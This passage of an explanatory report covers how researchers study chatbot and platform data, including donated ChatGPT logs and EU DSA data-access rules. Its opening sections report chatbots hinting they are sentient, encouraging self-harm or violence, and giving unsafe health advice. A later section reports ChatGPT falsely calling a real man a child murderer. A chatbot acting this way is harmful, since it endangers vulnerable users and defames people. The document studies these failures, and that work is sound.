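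The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and used another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply them. It labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient. When the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The researchers say such messages could prolong conversations or result from heavy use.

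Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged as belonging to the most serious categories. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violence, so nearly two in five of the violence flags were false alarms. The researchers did not check all the unflagged messages in the same way, so the model may have missed others.

When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or referred them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper twice says that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but once gives that figure as 17%. The lower figure is probably a mix-up with the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

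These percentages come from 19 extreme cases and cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users have such conversations. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study cannot show how people who become delusional differ from people who use chatbots just as heavily without harm. That would require comparison logs from similar people. The logs were also often incomplete, and for nine of the 19 people the researchers could not tell which model had replied.

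Written accounts can cover more people than donated chat logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, some from people other than the user, and rated delusions as present in 102. Reports can describe what happened to a person outside the chat, which may not appear in a log, but they are not reliable evidence of what the chatbot said.

More common problems show up in the chat histories of ordinary users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the safety of ChatGPT's replies in the 15,555 conversations about health. In each country, 21% to 26% of these conversations contained at least one high-risk reply, such as unsafe advice on medication.

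They then repeated the scoring with a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. Scores for fitness advice changed most, because an exercise plan that suits most people can injure someone who has had surgery. Researchers using test accounts would miss this unless they invented the right medical history.

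However, ChatGPT had no memory of earlier conversations for at least the first year of the data. For that period, the second score shows that the advice was risky for the person, but not that ChatGPT failed to use information it had access to. No clinicians scored the replies. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but the researcher knew that the model had already flagged them.

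The study also found that the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations were more likely to count as high-risk. The researchers mention longer conversations as one possible reason for the rise. Scoring only the first reply in each conversation would help test this.

### Surveys, public logs and providers' own studies

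Asking people how they use chatbots is cheaper than collecting their conversations. Voncken's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared the two methods. Of 93 people who started a survey, 24 donated their ChatGPT histories. To protect their anonymity, Voncken did not link the histories to the survey answers, but compared the 24 histories with the answers of 24 survey respondents.

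The two groups had used ChatGPT for similar lengths of time and used it about equally often on a typical day, but they differed much more in how they used it. Respondents were 54 percentage points more likely to describe their typical message as a short paragraph, while one-sentence messages were 42 points more common in the logs. The median respondent reported two types of task, compared with four in the logs. Coding and translation were especially likely to be missing from respondents' answers.

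Voncken concludes that surveys measure the amount of use fairly well but miss short, routine exchanges. That is plausible, but with 24 people in each group, the 54-point gap is only 13 people. The groups may also have had different habits, and the survey asked what people "usually" do, while a log includes everything. A study that linked each person's answers to their own log could separate poor memory from these other explanations.

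Public log collections offer far more conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers ran a website where people could use ChatGPT without an account if they agreed that their conversations could be shared. The first public version contained about 1 million conversations, and Karnam and colleagues used a later one with 4.7 million. About 95% of its users had only one conversation, but some people may have been counted as several users because WildChat linked messages by internet address, which can change.

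Providers have the most data. OpenAI's main usage study draws on a service with about 700 million weekly users, and Anthropic publishes similar analyses of Claude. Microsoft has studied more than 500,000 health conversations with its Copilot chatbot.

| | InVivoGPT | WildChat | OpenAI's usage study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conversations | 300 paid volunteers with long histories | 2.6 million users of a research website | A sample of ChatGPT users |
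| Following one person over time | Yes, often for years | Rarely | Possible for OpenAI, but not for outsiders |
| Did users know about the research when they wrote? | Mostly not | Yes | They did not write for a study |
| Information about users | What they report themselves | Location, from internet addresses | Partly inferred from names |
| Can outsiders read the conversations? | No | Yes | No |

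Sample size matters most for rare events. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 300 people in a given week would have a 64% chance of including none of these users. Researchers who want to know how often people in distress turn to ChatGPT therefore need OpenAI's records. But they cannot check how OpenAI's software recognised these conversations, and Moore and colleagues warn that such software can miss euphemisms for suicide. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may eventually let researchers request the underlying data.

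Donated conversations allow a partial check on providers' results. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) sorted their volunteers' conversations into categories that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. They found that 55% to 64% were for personal use and that coursework was about as common as work. They then used software to group the conversations without fixed categories. This separated uses that OpenAI's scheme combines under "Practical Guidance", such as questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. The volunteers did paid tasks online and many were students, so differences from OpenAI's figures do not prove that OpenAI is wrong.

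Outsiders cannot fully check donation studies either. Karnam and colleagues published their code but do not share the conversations, which they will delete within three years of finishing the research. Someone who doubts the findings on steering therefore cannot relabel the same conversations. But they can recruit new donors and repeat the study, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can draw a new sample of ChatGPT's users.

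### When a chatbot makes false claims about a person

A chatbot can also produce personal data about people who have never used it. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. The privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints testing how these rules apply to ChatGPT.

noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024, for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. He had asked OpenAI to give him his data and to correct or erase the error. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that this would also block other information about him. According to noyb, OpenAI also failed to say what data it processed about him, where the data came from or who had received them.

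The second, more serious complaint was filed in Norway in March 2025. A man had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. OpenAI answered that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that adding web search had since made its answers more accurate. noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer repeated the story, but argued that the false information might remain in the model and that a general warning about mistakes did not excuse the error.

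Neither complaint led to a quick ruling. The Austrian authority passed the first to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish authority received it in September 2024 and was still working on it when noyb filed the second.

Access requests are hard to apply to a language model because it contains no separate file on each person that the company could copy. The model generates statements about a person when someone asks, using patterns learned in training and sometimes web pages it has just found. A company may therefore argue that it holds nothing about the person beyond their account. The EU's data protection authorities weakened this argument in December 2024, when they said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must examine each case.

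Someone about whom ChatGPT makes false claims should collect evidence before complaining, because the company may change the model. One screenshot proves that ChatGPT made a false claim once, but not that it does so regularly. Asking the same question many times in new conversations, with memory turned off, is more informative. The person should record the date, the model's name, whether it searched the web and every answer. As with donated logs, a sample can miss rare errors. If 100 attempts produce no false claim, the model could still make one in up to 3% of answers to that question. The person should also ask the company for any training documents or stored outputs that name them. If the false claim came from a web page, they may also need to get that page corrected.

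## Public platform data and the study of content moderation

When a platform removes a user's post about a war, her own data cannot show how many similar posts it removed that week. The DSA provides evidence on such questions through public-data access under Article 40(12) and the statements of reasons that platforms send to a public database.

### Who qualifies, and who decides

*Article 40 DSA*, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's guide for applicants, lists five conditions for access to public data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, show that they need it to study a systemic risk, and use it only for that purpose.

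Researchers apply directly to the platform, and a national coordinator cannot make the request for them. The practical argument for this is that the data are already public, so they need less protection than internal records, and that a regulator's review could take months when a researcher wants to follow an election as it happens. But this arrangement also lets a company decide who is qualified to study it.

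Companies have used that power very differently. Seiling and colleagues counted 8 questions on Snap's application form and 55 on Meta's, which asks for the applicant's date of birth. Some researchers reported long exchanges in which a platform pressed them to keep narrowing their purpose and the data they wanted.

### What counts as publicly accessible

The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", so platforms have defined it themselves. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its research tool.

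They tested how much the definition matters during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They ran test accounts, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to those accounts, and looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Meta's tool covers only Instagram accounts with enough followers, and this rule alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts.

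Bekavac and Palmieri argue that any post a platform recommends to users should count as public, along with all the data the platform sends to their devices. It is hard to call a post private when the platform shows it to strangers. The main objection is that someone with 50 followers, for example, may not expect researchers to collect her videos, even if Instagram recommends one of them widely.

Bekavac and Palmieri would protect such people by setting conditions on access rather than by excluding their posts. They also point out that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. This answers X's confidentiality claims well, but it answers the privacy objection less well, because the people who wrote the posts did not necessarily agree to the sale either.

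### Interfaces, libraries and scraping

Researchers usually collect public data in one of three ways:

| Method | How it works | What the platform controls |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | The researcher's software sends queries and receives structured records | Which posts and details are available, and how many queries are allowed |
| Content library | The researcher searches a collection that the platform maintains, sometimes only within a secure system | The same, and often what the researcher can take away |
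| Scraping | The researcher's software copies pages as users see them | Whether to block the software |

APIs and content libraries are convenient, but researchers who use only them cannot tell what the platform has left out. Scraping provides an independent check but is legally riskier, because platforms' terms of service often forbid it and X has sued researchers.

In its 2025 decision against X, the Commission found that banning eligible researchers from scraping public data contradicts Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that researchers do not need the platform's permission first, because waiting for it could cause undue delay. They still have to meet the five conditions and comply with data protection law. If the platform detects and blocks their software, they may have to prove their eligibility before continuing.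 Researchers who scrape should therefore prepare the same evidence as for an application, covering their funding, their security measures and the systemic risk they are studying.

### How X handled applications

The best figures on applications come from the Commission's investigation of X. A committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the Commission's decision in January 2026. Marsh and Seiling report that X had no defined process for assessing applications during the first five months of the duty and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications.

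That figure covers only one month, and the redactions hide most of the others. A low acceptance rate could also mean that many applicants did not qualify. However, the Commission found that X had rejected people on grounds that the law does not allow. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, while demanding answers from applicants within two weeks. It told the Commission that only three employees assessed applications, all of them part-time.

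The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German research project, runs a tracker to which applicants for platform data can send their correspondence with platforms. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that none of the tracked applicants to X received direct access. People who had trouble may be more likely to share their correspondence, so the tracker is better evidence of how X refused applications than of how often it did.

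Comparable acceptance rates for other platforms are harder to find. In October 2025, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and its partners tried a more systematic test by asking services including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube and X for a daily list of the most viral posts in each EU country (AlgorithmWatch, *Reality check and a special present*, 2025). Sending similar requests to many companies makes their responses easier to compare.

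### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The rest concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its database of advertisements.

The Commission found that X had applied the conditions too strictly, run a poor review process, set quotas that were too low and banned scraping. It also rejected several of X's grounds for refusal, which is useful to anyone applying to another platform:

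- **Location.** A platform cannot turn researchers away for being based outside the EU.
- **Affiliation.** A platform cannot refuse someone just because they do not belong to an institution.
- **Cost.** Charging researchers for public data unlawfully restricts access, particularly when they have no free alternative.
- **Subject.** Research can concern how people use a platform as well as how the company designed it.

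X read the last condition narrowly. A researcher in Boston who wanted to compare election interference around the world could have failed it because only some of the posts concerned the EU. The Commission accepts such comparisons when they help explain a risk in the EU. Marsh and Seiling think platforms may now turn to other grounds for refusing access, such as weak data protection or doubts about an applicant's independence.

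The decision gave X 90 working days to fix the problems with researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X proposed to provide free access, process applications faster and change its terms so that they no longer ban eligible researchers from scraping. In June 2026 the board of national coordinators judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of how X proposed to have it audited. The Commission accepted the plan in July after clarifying several points (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)).

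X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. Bekavac and Palmieri warn that the promise of "appropriate volumes of data" is undefined, and that X could still use technical measures to block scrapers. They want the auditor to compare what researchers receive with what users see. Checking only that X has an application form and a fee waiver would not reveal missing posts.

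X is also trying to overturn the decision at the EU's General Court. It argues, among other things, that the Commission read duties about the scope and method of access into Article 40(12) that the article does not contain (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026)). In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents researchers, has also asked to intervene. If X wins its argument about Article 40(12), other platforms could use the ruling to offer less access.

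### Meta and TikTok

In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to EUbusiness, it objected to burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Meta told DW that it denied breaking the law and had already changed its data access tools.

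Meta settled other parts of its case on 30 November 2026, when the Commission accepted binding commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. The findings on researchers' access remain unresolved, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). TikTok's December 2025 settlement concerned advertising, so it did not cover researchers' access either.

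A Commission spokesperson said there were no similar agreements in its other investigations because platforms had not offered strong enough commitments (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026)). A researcher who was refused data in 2024 could therefore still be waiting for the Commission to act more than two years later.

### Democracy Reporting International's suits against X

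Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies public debate and elections, sought quicker access to data by suing X on 4 February 2025, shortly before Germany's federal election. It brought the case with the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German legal organisation, and sought data on the reach of posts and on likes and shares. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide access, Euronews (2025) reported.

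The court lifted its order after a hearing in May, and X did not have to hand over any data in that case (heise online's *Data access for researchers*).

The second suit concerned Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, which DRI planned to study for foreign interference and networks of automated accounts. X refused DRI's application on 12 December 2025, and DRI went to court five days later. The Regional Court ruled on 23 December that it had no jurisdiction, and DRI appealed.

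On 17 February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) reversed that ruling. It ordered X to give DRI access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The order took effect immediately, 67 days after X's refusal and 54 days before the vote.

The court ruled that DRI has a right to public data that it can enforce in court, so researchers do not have to rely on regulators. It also ruled that German courts can hear such a case even though X has its EU base in Ireland (MLex's *X ordered to provide data access under DSA to researchers* (2026)). A researcher can therefore sue close to home, in a language and legal system she knows.

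But this was an urgent procedure in one country, and the EU's courts have not yet settled the question, so a court elsewhere could disagree. DRI also had experienced lawyers and an election date that made its case urgent. A researcher with a less urgent question may find it harder to get a fast order, and an ordinary lawsuit could outlast her funding.

### Statements of reasons and their database

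Public data show what is on a platform, but much less about what the platform has taken down. The statement of reasons fills part of this gap. Article 17 of the DSA requires one when a service removes a post, makes it less visible, stops payments for it or suspends the account. The statement must include:

- what the service did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts behind the decision, including whether someone reported the content
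- whether software detected the content or took part in the decision
- the law or the rule in the service's terms that it relied on
- how the user can challenge the decision

A user whose post was removed should therefore be able to learn whether software found the post and whether software decided to remove it. The answers can differ, because software may flag a post that a moderator then removes, or a person may report a post that software removes without a moderator.

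The DSA Transparency Database holds copies of the statements in which platforms explain their moderation decisions. The copies contain no personal data, and anyone can download them without applying for access. Platforms designated as very large began submitting them in September 2023 and most others in February 2024, while micro and small companies are exempt. Each entry records whether the platform detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

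### How much moderation is automated

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million statements from a two-month period soon after the database opened. Platforms reported using automation to detect and decide on most of the content they restricted.

A high overall share of automated decisions does not mean that most platforms automate most decisions, because platforms that file many statements dominate any overall figure. TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Suppose one platform files 9 million statements, 90% of them automated, and another files 1 million, 10% of them automated. The overall share is 82%, although the average of the two platforms is 50%. Researchers should therefore report each platform separately.

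The gap between TikTok and X is also hard to interpret. TikTok may enforce stricter rules, or its users may break the rules more often. The companies may also count differently. If a platform suspends an account with 1,000 posts, it could file one statement for the account or many for the posts.

X reported that it had not automated any of its moderation decisions. This was implausible for a platform of its size, and it conflicted with X's own transparency report, which described automated enforcement. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, and checked them against the platforms' transparency reports.

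In a comparison of the platforms' two disclosures, a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Some of them arose because the database's structure did not fit everything platforms had to report. Although a mismatch does not show which disclosure is wrong, it does show that researchers can't treat the automation fields as measurements, because the companies fill them in themselves.

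The label "partly automated" is especially vague. It could describe software that only sorts reports for a moderator, or a moderator who approves hundreds of the software's decisions an hour. A similar question arose in the dispute over Uber's human reviews, which a Dutch court examined and found to be merely symbolic. A database entry does not give researchers enough information to judge whether a moderator's review was more than that.

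In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.58 billion moderation decisions by eight large platforms in the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They thought platforms might moderate differently as the vote approached, but found no significant change.

The researchers could not tell whether platforms had failed to adapt or had made changes that the database did not show. A platform could, for example, have moved experienced moderators to political posts without changing the number of removals. The figures average about 6.5 million decisions a day, compared with about 3.5 million in the first 100 days. Platforms may have removed more content or reported more of what they removed.

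### What removal records leave out

The database does not contain the posts, so researchers cannot check whether a platform was right to remove them. It also has no entries for posts that broke the rules and stayed up. The platform uses software called a classifier to score how likely a post is to break a rule. It removes posts that score above a threshold, or sends them to a moderator. Wrongful removals and missed violations both depend on that threshold.

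Imagine a platform with 1 million new posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. These invented figures show what might happen at two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Posts wrongly removed | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 2,800 | 1,000 |

Only the first row would appear in the database. An outsider would see removals rise from 9,000 to 14,000, but could not tell whether the platform had lowered its threshold or users had broken the rule more often. The lower threshold catches more of the bad posts, but 36% of its removals are mistakes, compared with 20% at the higher one.

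The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their moderation software's accuracy and possible error rate in their transparency reports. The companies produce these figures themselves, and outsiders cannot recalculate them without access to the posts and the moderation decisions. If a company counts only successful appeals as errors, it will miss mistakes that users did not challenge. A low error rate could then mean either that the software is accurate or that few users appeal.

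Public-data access can help researchers a little in studying posts that platforms leave up. A researcher could take a random sample of visible posts and judge how many break the platform's rules. She could then estimate how much rule-breaking content remains at a given moment, though the estimate would depend on her reading of the rules. She would not know whether the platform had reviewed a post and decided to keep it or had never noticed it.

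Wrongful removals are harder to study because the researcher has to save posts before they disappear. Bekavac and Palmieri did this with their test accounts. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts they recorded were no longer available through TikTok's research tool, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Many had broken TikTok's terms of service, but users also delete their own posts, so the figures are not removal rates. Researchers who save posts also need a policy for those that users later delete, since keeping them may override the users' wishes.

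Even with a saved copy of a post, a researcher usually can't find the matching statement of reasons, because the public entry contains neither the post nor its author's name. She could ask the author for the statement, which is practical for a few dozen cases but not for millions. Meta's and TikTok's research tools also largely omit data on moderation labels and reduced visibility. To compare a classifier's scores with moderators' decisions, she would have to apply for internal data through vetted access.

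## Applying for internal data as a vetted researcher

A researcher who wants a platform's classifier scores or recommendation histories applies to a regulator rather than to the platform. Article 40(4) of the DSA provides for this vetted access, but researchers could not use it until the European Commission had set out the procedure in a delegated act, a detailed regulation required by the DSA. That act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), is dated 1 July 2025 and took effect at the end of October 2025. By mid-September 2026, researchers had filed at least 49 applications, and regulators had approved none.

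If the route starts to work, it could answer questions that the other methods leave open. The delegated act's examples of data that researchers can request include:

- what individual users saw and how they engaged with it
- the data a service uses to personalise recommendations
- the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do
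- records of changes to moderation systems, and archives of moderated content

Records of changes could show, for example, whether a jump in removals followed a lower threshold or a real increase in rule-breaking.

### Where to apply

Researchers apply through the Commission's DSA Data Access Portal. They can file with the coordinator in the country where their institution is based or with the one in the country where the service has its EU base. If they file at home, the home coordinator writes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the other coordinator, which makes the decision. For most large platforms, the deciding coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland, which encourages EU researchers to apply at home because it expects many applications. A researcher in Boston has no home coordinator, so she would apply to Coimisiún na Meán directly.

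According to Coimisiún na Meán, the coordinator approves named people for only one project, and each application can cover only one service. A study comparing three platforms therefore needs three applications.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can be a non-profit that does scientific research to support a public-interest mission. Freelance researchers and journalists without such an affiliation can use only public-data access.

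### The refused request to TikTok

The best-documented application so far failed. Goanta and Iamnitchi, two of the applicants, describe it in detail in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities wanted to know how paid political content had spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost.

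The team asked for public data, such as posts under particular hashtags, that was hard to get because of faults in TikTok's research interface. It also asked for internal data, including content that users had reported, records of videos shared outside the platform, and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

A research team applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. It found the team had failed five of the seven conditions.

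| Condition | What the coordinator looks for | The TikTok application |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Proof, such as an employment contract | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration that covers this project | Failed: too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, the amount and the duration | Not among the failures |
| Security, confidentiality and data protection | The risks, and the measures to reduce them | Failed: not enough proof |
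| Necessary and proportionate access | Reasons for the data and the period requested | Failed: not enough justification |
| Research on systemic risk or measures against it | A link between the project and a listed risk | Not among the failures |
| Free publication of results | A commitment to publish | Failed: unclear what they could publish without harming data protection |

The team's subject was not the problem, because elections are on the DSA's list of systemic risks and the Commission had opened its own investigation into TikTok's election risks in December 2024. A team studying a less obvious risk might have more trouble with this condition.

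The first and most avoidable failure was that all three researchers sent proof of their full-time university jobs in a language that the Irish coordinator does not accept. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the coordinator assesses documents only in English or Irish. The decision fell under Irish law, and the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, but the team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply because they filed in the Netherlands.

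Goanta and Iamnitchi would now treat an application as a legal request that someone could challenge in court, rather than as a grant proposal. They reused the kind of data management plan that had won them research funding, and it was not enough. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer, information security staff and data managers from the start. Teams that span several universities also need to agree on common security standards and on who is liable if data leaks.

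They also think they applied too early. They applied partly to test the procedure, before the regulators had published much guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish coordinator's guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the refusal.

Later applicants have that guidance, but they will still find it difficult to justify the data they request. Suppose a researcher wants to compare a classifier's scores with moderators' decisions. If she asks for every post and score from the past three years, she will struggle to show that she needs them all. She has a better case if she asks for a random sample of 50,000 posts from the eight weeks around a suspected change, with the score, threshold and final decision for each post, and no usernames. She can explain what each field is for and why eight weeks is long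 enough.

If some of the data are available elsewhere, she also has to explain why she cannot use that source. Under the delegated act, she can do this by showing that the source is unreliable or that its format is unsuitable. A team in the TikTok applicants' position could keep a log of failed queries to the research interface, or compare the interface's results with what test accounts saw to show which posts are missing.

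Goanta and Iamnitchi summarise the refusal but do not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the coordinator was. Two team members had taken part in a pilot on how the procedure would work, which suggests that less experienced teams would also have struggled at that stage.

A refused applicant can reapply. Irish law also lets the applicant request a review within 14 days, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of the statute. An independent reviewer can recommend that the coordinator reconsider, but cannot overturn the refusal. Reapplying is probably better for a problem such as a missing translation, although it means waiting up to 80 working days again.

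### From approval to delivery

If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the service a reasoned request that sets the start and end dates for access and the conditions under which the researchers will work. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

The service can then ask for an amendment on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information. It must propose an alternative, such as different data that serve the same purpose. If it disagrees with the coordinator's decision on the amendment, it can ask for mediation. The table gives the limits in the DSA and the delegated act.

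| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application, including any opinion from the home coordinator | Coordinator where the service is established | 80 working days from filing; it can extend this if it gives reasons and a new date |
| Request for an amendment | Service | 15 days from receiving the reasoned request |
| Decision on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Service | 5 working days from that decision |
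| Choice of a mediator and start of mediation | Coordinator and service | 20 working days from the request for mediation |
| Mediation | Coordinator and service, and the researcher if invited | At most 40 working days |
| Access to the data | Service | The date in the reasoned request |
| Notice to the coordinator that access has begun | Service | 3 working days |

A researcher whose request goes through every step could wait 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, before the service has to deliver any data. The coordinator can shorten the wait by declining to take part in mediation. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision on the amendment stands.

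A lawsuit could take much longer, and either side can start one before, during or after mediation. The Irish statute requires a service to provide access once the coordinator has issued a reasoned request. But *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a client note by the law firm Matheson, advises that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may need to challenge the request as soon as it arrives, through the appeal routes in Irish law. The firm expects case law to develop quickly.

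The coordinator decides how the researchers receive the data. The service may send them files through a secure connection, or let the researchers analyse the data in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system from which they cannot copy the data. The service or an outside provider can run this system. Its operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project.

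Services must also supply the documents that researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. A table of classifier scores is of little use to someone who does not know when the company changed the classifier. Services can't ban standard analytical software or demand that researchers delete data early, unless the reasoned request allows it.

According to Coimisiún na Meán, researchers have to submit a new application if they want to extend their access, add a colleague or use the data for a second project. Applicants should therefore request enough time to respond to reviewers, and name everyone who may need to see the data. Coimisiún na Meán sets no maximum team size, but each member has to meet the conditions.

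### The record so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. The applications covered subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. In Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access, but regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start.

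The latest available account, from September, is Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller reported that coordinators question applicants over several rounds before considering approval, and that they had not approved any applications.

By the time of that talk, 80 working days had passed since the May count. So for each of the 49 applications, the coordinator must have refused it, extended the deadline or missed the deadline, unless the applicants withdrew or had to start again. The rounds of questions suggest that extensions are common, so researchers should not plan a project around getting a decision within 80 working days.

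Platforms approve a larger share of applications when they do the vetting themselves. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) cites TikTok's disclosure that it accepted 76% of applications for data access in the first half of 2025, up from 34% in the previous six months. Those applications were for less sensitive data, so the difference in approval rates does not show that regulators are stricter than companies.

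Outsiders will find it hard to calculate an approval rate even after the first approvals. Coordinators publish an overview of each reasoned request, but Coimisiún na Meán does not publish details of refusals, so someone using the portal to judge how well the route works would see only the successes. The TikTok case is public only because the applicants wrote about it.

### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) studied how companies interpreted the word in a 2024 consultation on the delegated act and in the data catalogues they later published. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should cover only raw quantitative datasets. Under that reading, the TikTok applicants could not have obtained the platform's internal enforcement guidelines, however well they justified the request.

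The companies' reading fits poorly with the final text of the delegated act, whose examples of data include records of changes to moderation systems, which may consist mostly of text. Coimisiún na Meán also tells applicants that they can request any type of data if they meet the conditions. The companies' reading still has some appeal, because "data" often means figures in a table and a right to any internal document would resemble a regulator's power to inspect a company, and a court could still adopt it.

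Meta raised a different objection, arguing that companies should not have to create data for researchers, for example by building software to log what a system does. The delegated act partly supports this, because a service can seek an amendment to a request if the data do not exist. This matters for research on recommender systems, which may need the list of videos the algorithm considered but did not show. If the platform discards that list as soon as it has ranked the videos, it can say it has nothing to hand over.

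It is hard to decide when a company is creating data and when it is only retrieving them. If a platform stores classifier scores in one system and moderators' decisions in another, the company could call a combination of the two a new dataset. A researcher can avoid this argument by asking for both tables with a shared identifier and combining them herself.

Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. *Seeing in the dark*, by Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), argues that vetted researchers need broad access to meet the DSA's aims. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) draws on their work to explain that the conditions for access can be hard to meet, because researchers must show that each request is necessary and proportionate but may not know enough about a company's records to be precise. It proposes a mandatory minimum scope for access, which would include data on coordinated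 networks of accounts.

A fixed minimum would help applicants, but each request would still need to be judged. Proportionality protects the people in the data as well as the company, and a dataset that is harmless in one project may identify people in another.

Each designated service must publish a data catalogue, which should reduce researchers' guesswork by describing the data they may request and how the service suggests providing them. The catalogues vary widely in quality. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and interfaces, while Zalando, an online clothes shop, listed the widest range of data, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. Klinger and colleagues cite the pornography site XNXX's catalogue as a good but incomplete example and Meta's as a bad one.

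Researchers can request data that the catalogues don't list. If a service's catalogue lists little, a researcher could look for clues about what other data exists in the service's published risk assessments and audit reports, or in a competitor's catalogue. For example, if Zalando lists its A/B tests, someone applying for another shop's data can describe the same kind of record and ask the coordinator to find out whether it exists.

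### Trade secrets and security

Companies have argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Bruns reports that Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data, as X did with public posts. This reply is weaker for moderation thresholds and ranking signals, which companies have more reason to keep secret. Spammers could exploit a known threshold, much as Uber feared that drivers would exploit its fraud rule.

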